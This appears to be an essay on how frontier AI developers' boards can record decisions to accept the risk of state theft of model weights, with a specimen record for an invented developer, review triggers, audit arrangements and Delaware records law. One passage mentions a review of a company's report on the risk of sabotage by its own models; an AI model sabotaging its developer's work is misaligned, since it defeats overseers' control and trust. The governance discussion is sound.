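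Setting a limit before estimating the risk keeps directors from fitting the limit to the company's current risk, but it creates a temptation to produce a low estimate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests dividing the risk into steps and having a different person estimate each one, so that nobody can easily manipulate the total. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, the paper suggests that a limit should inform the decision without settling it. For example, if the limit is crossed, managers might have to notify the board or a regulator, who could have the power to refuse.

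Under NIST guidance by Quinn and colleagues, a company may accept a risk only if it falls within the company's tolerance. Suppose a board has decided that no model capable of automating AI research may stay on systems below SL4. If a developer at SL3 trains such a model, it can't accept the threat and has to improve its protection or give up the model, unless the directors openly vote to change the limit. Managers who quietly make an exception breach the limit. The Financial Stability Board wants companies to have a policy for telling both the board and the regulator about serious breaches.

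These standards fit AI developers imperfectly. A bank sets its risk appetite according to its capital, the money that absorbs its losses, but no developer has enough money to absorb the harm a stolen model could do. The banking principles focus mainly on customers and shareholders, and NIST's guidance focuses mainly on an organisation's own objectives, so a board that copied either would leave out most of the people at risk. Koessler and colleagues propose thresholds based on harm to society, which are a better starting point for setting the limit.

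A company can also have good paperwork and bad security. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that kept risk registers and had policies for handling incidents, yet was hacked in 2017 through a known flaw it had not repaired.

### What belongs in the record

NIST's basic tool is a risk register, a table with one row per risk. Each row lists a short description, the likelihood and impact, the chosen response and its cost, an owner, and a status. A longer "risk detail record" holds the assumptions, the people involved, and the dates of past and future assessments.

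A developer should describe the asset and the attacker more precisely than most companies do. "The weights" could mean one finished file or dozens of unfinished versions and backups, and a thief needs only one useful copy. If the developer uses RAND's attacker classes and names the kind of insider, a later reader can see which thefts the directors had in mind.

The record should name the person who made the estimate, so that directors can compare that person's forecasts with what happens and ask someone else if the forecasts are poor. Naming the person also makes it easier for directors to use a defence under Delaware law, which protects directors who rely in good faith on officers or on experts whom the company chose with reasonable care.

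NIST's suggested fields do not include rejected options or dissent, and a developer should add both. If the board turned down a six-month delay because a rival was two months behind, the next board can check whether that gap has changed. Written dissent gives the board a specific argument to test at its next meeting. It also helps against groupthink, which Quinn and colleagues list among the common biases in assessing threats.

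They also distinguish between the person who manages a risk and the person who answers for it. For a state-level threat, the person who answers for it should be able to stop the work, which usually means the chief executive.

Finally, the board should record when its decision expires and which people outside the company it has told. Without an expiry date, a decision meant for one training run can become permanent policy.

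A foreign intelligence service would want to read the record of the board's decision. The board should keep technical details in an annex that directors read only on company premises, because a part-time director's laptop is much easier to break into than the systems that hold the model weights.

### A specimen

Larkfield AI is an invented developer at SL3. It is training a model, L7, that may be able to automate AI research. A real record would give people's names as well as their titles.

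| Entry | Larkfield's record for L7 |
|---|---|
| Decision | On 11 January 2027, the board voted 6 to 2 to continue training L7 on systems at SL3. Nobody may release L7 or use it for AI research under this decision. |
| Asset | L7's weights, including unfinished versions and backups, at two named data centres. Our training methods need a separate decision. |
| Threats accepted | Operations in OC4 and OC5, including employees and contractors who steal for a government. We must still stop attackers up to OC3 and insiders who act alone. |
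| Limit | No model that can automate AI research may stay on systems below SL4. L7 reaches this limit if it completes 50% of our fixed set of week-long research tasks unaided. To leave a margin, we stop at 35%. Its latest score is 22%. |
| Estimate | The chance that a state copies the weights within 90 days is between 1% and 8%, most likely 3% (about 12% over a year). The head of security and five outside experts made this estimate. One of the experts preferred 15%. |
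| Harm to others | A thief could speed up its own AI research and remove L7's safeguards. We have no reliable figure for the harm, so we rely on the limit above. |
| Options rejected | Pause until we reach SL4, in about ten months: the majority thought we would lose our lead and much of our safety research. Continue without new measures: all eight directors refused. |
| Compensating measures | By 1 February, cut the number of people who can reach the weights from 55 to 30, with no contractors, and install hardware caps on outgoing data at both sites. Test L7 every two weeks. |
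| Owner | The chief executive answers for the decision. The head of security runs the measures and may cut off all access without asking anyone. |
| Expiry | 11 April 2027. Unless the board votes again, staff stop training and keep only two encrypted copies of the weights, both offline. |
| Early review | Staff suspend training at once, and the board meets within 72 hours, if any event on the attached list occurs. |
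| Dissent | Two directors voted against. They think L7 could pass 35% between tests, and they want the data caps working before training continues. |
| Told outside the company | The FBI and the EU's AI Office, on 13 January. We will publish a summary without technical details on 31 January. |

The estimate is the weakest entry, but little depends on it. On 1 February, anyone with access to the logs can check whether 30 or 41 people can reach the weights. Training stops at the expiry date if the directors can't agree or forget to meet, so those who want to continue have to get the board to agree.

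The test score is less reliable than it looks. It will be too low if testers fail to draw out everything L7 can do, and a fixed set of tasks may miss an ability that matters. The dissenting directors also make a strong point about the two-week gap. A reader who thinks the majority was wrong can at least see which of its reasons to dispute.

### Why "industry-leading security" binds nobody

Suppose Larkfield's directors had instead adopted a single sentence: "We maintain industry-leading security and keep risks at an acceptable level." In late January, the head of security learns that the data caps will be six weeks late. Under the specimen, the directors would have to reconsider their decision, but the single sentence wouldn't require anyone to act, because it contains no caps or dates. It also gives no guidance to an engineer who wants to put a third copy of the weights in a cheaper data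 centre.

"Industry-leading" also makes the standard depend on rivals. If every developer is at SL3, the one with slightly better logs leads the industry, even though a state can still steal from it. The Financial Stability Board says a company may consider its peers when it sets limits, but should not base them strictly on that comparison.

Companies do publish sentences of this kind. In 2018 Google promised that it would proceed where there was a material risk of harm only if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues count this as a risk threshold, though "a very vague one". Google decides what counts as a benefit and by how much the benefits must outweigh the risks, so an outsider could hardly ever show that it had broken its promise.

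American aviation rules are far more exact. Failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, and as Ziosi and colleagues note, the regulator sets that figure, not the companies. Nobody can yet enforce such a limit for stolen weights, but a board can still count copies, people and days.

Boasting about security is not even the safe choice legally, as SolarWinds found when the SEC sued over claims on its website.

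### What should force an early review

Internal auditors in most industries review high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues argue that this is too infrequent for much of what AI developers do. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work. A board that had accepted a threat for the whole of 2025 would by then have been relying on an outdated assessment of its attackers.

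Larkfield's attached list might contain these events:

- L7 scores 35% or more on the research tasks, or gains more than ten points between two tests.
- A red team reaches the weights, or someone finds a copy or transfer that nobody can explain.
- A protective measure is more than two weeks late, or more than 30 people can reach the weights after 1 February.
- An employee with access reports an approach from a foreign service, or fails a background check.
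- A government agency warns of an operation against Larkfield or a close rival.
- The company wants to add a data centre or cloud provider.
- A rival confirms a theft, or publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

The company could observe nearly all of these before a theft, or without having to detect one. The board can also use the list to loosen its rules. If a rival published an equally good model, stealing L7 would add less danger, and the board might reasonably relax some measures.

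Quinn and colleagues recommend indicators that warn a company as it approaches a limit. Larkfield could notify its directors when L7 scores 28%, which would give them time to prepare for a pause before the score reaches 35%.

Somebody other than the chief executive should be able to declare that one of these events has happened, because executives lose the most from a pause. The board could give this power to the head of internal audit, and to any two directors acting together. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a focused audit takes six to eight weeks, so the company should restrict access first and investigate afterwards. Larkfield could use the UK code's yearly exercise to rehearse receiving a test score of 36% a week before a product launch, and see whether anyone stops the training.

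### Who can challenge management

Independent testers can show directors whether an attack works, provided the people being tested do not control the exercise. A head of security who hires the red team can narrow its targets or soften its report. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) suggests that internal auditors commission the red team instead.

Internal audit is a team inside the company that checks how well the company manages risk and reports directly to the board. Many large companies divide risk management into three "lines". At an AI developer, the researchers who train models would be the first line, the security and risk specialists who support and question them would be the second, and internal audit would be the third.

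Schuett saw no public sign that the leading AI developers had such a team, though some may have set one up since. The role is hard to fill because few people know both AI and auditing. Auditors can also lose their independence if executives influence them informally, and a weak team could give directors false confidence.

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the audits. Employees can examine secret systems without taking information outside the company, but outsiders may suspect them of judging their own work too kindly. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company would have to show its secrets to more people or limit what the firm can check. They prefer the third option, a mixture in which an employee runs the audits and brings in specialists, and only insiders see the most sensitive material.

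Specialists can confirm less when they are shown only part of the evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to a list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. Directors should ask what a reviewer could see before they treat a review as confirmation.

The board should also ask whether the reviewer assessed compliance or adequacy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance, meaning whether a company follows its own rules, from adequacy, meaning whether those rules are good enough. A compliance reviewer could confirm that only 30 people can reach L7's weights without asking whether 30 is too many. When a company's standard leaves out state attackers, a clean compliance review provides no information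 about them, so the board also needs an adequacy review.

A director with a security clearance, or official permission to see classified information, could hear warnings that the rest of the board cannot. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, to its board in 2024. But former intelligence officials are not entitled to new secrets, because the government still has to decide that they need them.

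A cleared director also can't share classified information with colleagues who lack clearance. The company should ask the agency for an unclassified version of its warning. If the agency refuses, the board can record that one director relied on classified information and how that director voted. The other directors then know that they are deferring to a reason they could not test.

Government agencies could also test a developer's defences, as the IFP proposal suggests, but their interests differ somewhat from the public's. An intelligence service may want to use a powerful model itself, and a government that fears falling behind a rival may prefer speed to safety. The board should record what it told an agency and what the agency replied, and it should not treat silence as approval.

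### Directors who gain from a faster release

Suppose a founder on the board owns 2% of a developer worth $500 billion. If a three-month delay cut the company's value by 2%, the founder would lose $200 million. A theft could also lower the value of the founder's shares, which gives the founder some reason to want good security, but most of the harm would fall on other people. These figures are invented, but it is common in this industry for founders to sit on the board and own very large stakes.

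The law does little about this conflict. Delaware courts generally do not treat directors as conflicted merely because they own the same shares as everyone else, since they gain and lose with the other shareholders. The state's public benefit corporation statute sets a similar rule for decisions that balance profit against other people's interests. This reasoning makes sense for a dispute between directors and shareholders, but it is much less convincing when the people at risk own no shares.

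Employees face the same pressure on a smaller scale. Schuett notes that researchers have strong incentives to release models quickly and may play down worrying test results without realising it. Because a pause is so expensive, the staff who judge whether protections are adequate have an incentive to conclude that they are.

A board can borrow from the rules on conflicted deals. In March 2025 Delaware created safe harbours for such deals, according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). For instance, informed approval by the directors with no stake in the deal can protect a transaction between a company and one of its own directors. A decision to keep training a model is not a deal of this kind, but the board could still require approval by a majority of the directors who own little or no stock. Executives and founders often understand the model best, so they should answer questions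 before leaving the room for the vote.

The record should list each director's financial interests in the company, its cloud providers and its competitors. Pay matters too, and the Financial Stability Board wants boards to structure executives' pay to encourage respect for the risk appetite. At a developer, the simplest first step would be to ensure that no bonus for the head of security or the model's testers depends on the model's release date.

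### Would a written record help people sue?

Lawyers sometimes advise directors to write down as little as possible, since a signed acceptance proves they knew about the threat. Some evidence supports this worry. In 2000 the economist Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors cases in which a company had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save and rejected the measure. The jurors tended to punish the company more for having done the analysis.

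The advice fits some lawsuits much better than others. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most derivative suits against directors of Delaware companies, has no juries. Its judges protect informed decisions, so a record showing that directors read an honest report and discussed alternatives is among their best defences. A suit against the company by people harmed by a stolen model could go to a jury, and the record could then seriously damage the company's defence.

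How much a record damages the developer's legal defense depends on what the directors decided. A record that they refused a cheap protection to save two weeks will help the victims, as it should, while a record that they bought every available protection and limited access to 30 people is evidence of reasonable care. Avoiding records wouldn't hide that the company knew about the threat, because its emails, red-team reports and published safety policies would still show it.

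### What shareholders can see

Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law lets a company's shareholders inspect some of its records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. Shareholders often use this right to prepare a derivative suit. Before 2025, the courts could let them read emails if the formal board documents were not enough for their purpose, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records* (2025).

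On 25 March 2025, Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. The new rules apply to requests made after 17 February that year (Goodwin, 2025). The law now lists the documents that shareholders can normally see, including minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to the board, and questionnaires about directors' independence. Informal emails are not on the list (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, 2025).

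Shareholders could therefore usually inspect an acceptance record, but usually not the emails behind it. The company may require them to keep what they read confidential, and may black out passages unrelated to their purpose for inspecting the record. These restrictions should protect many technical details, though a careful board would still keep such details in the separate annex.

The wording of the list creates an odd incentive not to act, because it covers materials that the board received in connection with actions it took. If directors read an alarming security report and did nothing, the company might argue that the report falls outside the list, though the minutes of the meeting would still be covered.

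These limits apply only to shareholders inspecting records under Section 220. Once a lawsuit gets past its first stage, both sides can normally demand relevant emails too, and a regulator or prosecutor may have its own power to obtain records. A board should write every record assuming that a judge will read it.

### What legal privilege can protect

American courts generally let a company keep its requests for legal advice, and its lawyers' answers, confidential. This privilege would cover a memo on whether California's law requires the company to report a break-in. It does not cover the facts of the break-in, or a business decision merely because a lawyer was present.

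This protection can be narrow. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million of Capital One's American customers and applicants in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report on the break-in from the security firm Mandiant. The bank argued that it could withhold the report as preparation for lawsuits, but in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered it to give the report to the customers who were suing. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

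Shareholders can sometimes see even a company's privileged legal advice. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld an order that Walmart give a pension fund privileged documents about alleged bribery in Mexico, because the fund had shown good cause and could not get the information elsewhere. Directors who defend a decision by saying that their lawyers approved it will usually have to reveal the advice.

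A board should keep legal advice in a separate memo and write the acceptance record as an ordinary business document. If it labelled everything "privileged", a court would probably reject the claim, and the label could keep the record from the engineers and auditors who have to act on it.

### The danger of having no record

Delaware's new limits on shareholders' access to company records mostly help companies that keep good records. If a company has no minutes of the relevant board meetings, a court can order it to produce whatever served the same purpose, which could include emails. Shareholders can also ask for other documents if they show a compelling need and present clear and convincing evidence that those documents are essential. The law firm Cooley says this exception could eventually make the limits ineffective.

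Missing minutes can also hurt directors early in a case, because a judge may infer that the board never discussed the subject. That inference helped the shareholders who sued Blue Bell's directors. Without minutes, a director who remembers a long conversation about foreign spies will have trouble proving it three years later.

Without a record of the decision, problems start long before any lawsuit. If the head of security leaves, the successor can't know that the board allowed 30 people access to the weights on condition that the data caps were working. New directors can't tell whether their predecessors rejected a pause for a good reason or never considered one.

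Destroying a record is worse than never writing one, because a company must preserve relevant documents once it expects a lawsuit. If it deletes electronic documents to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the company.
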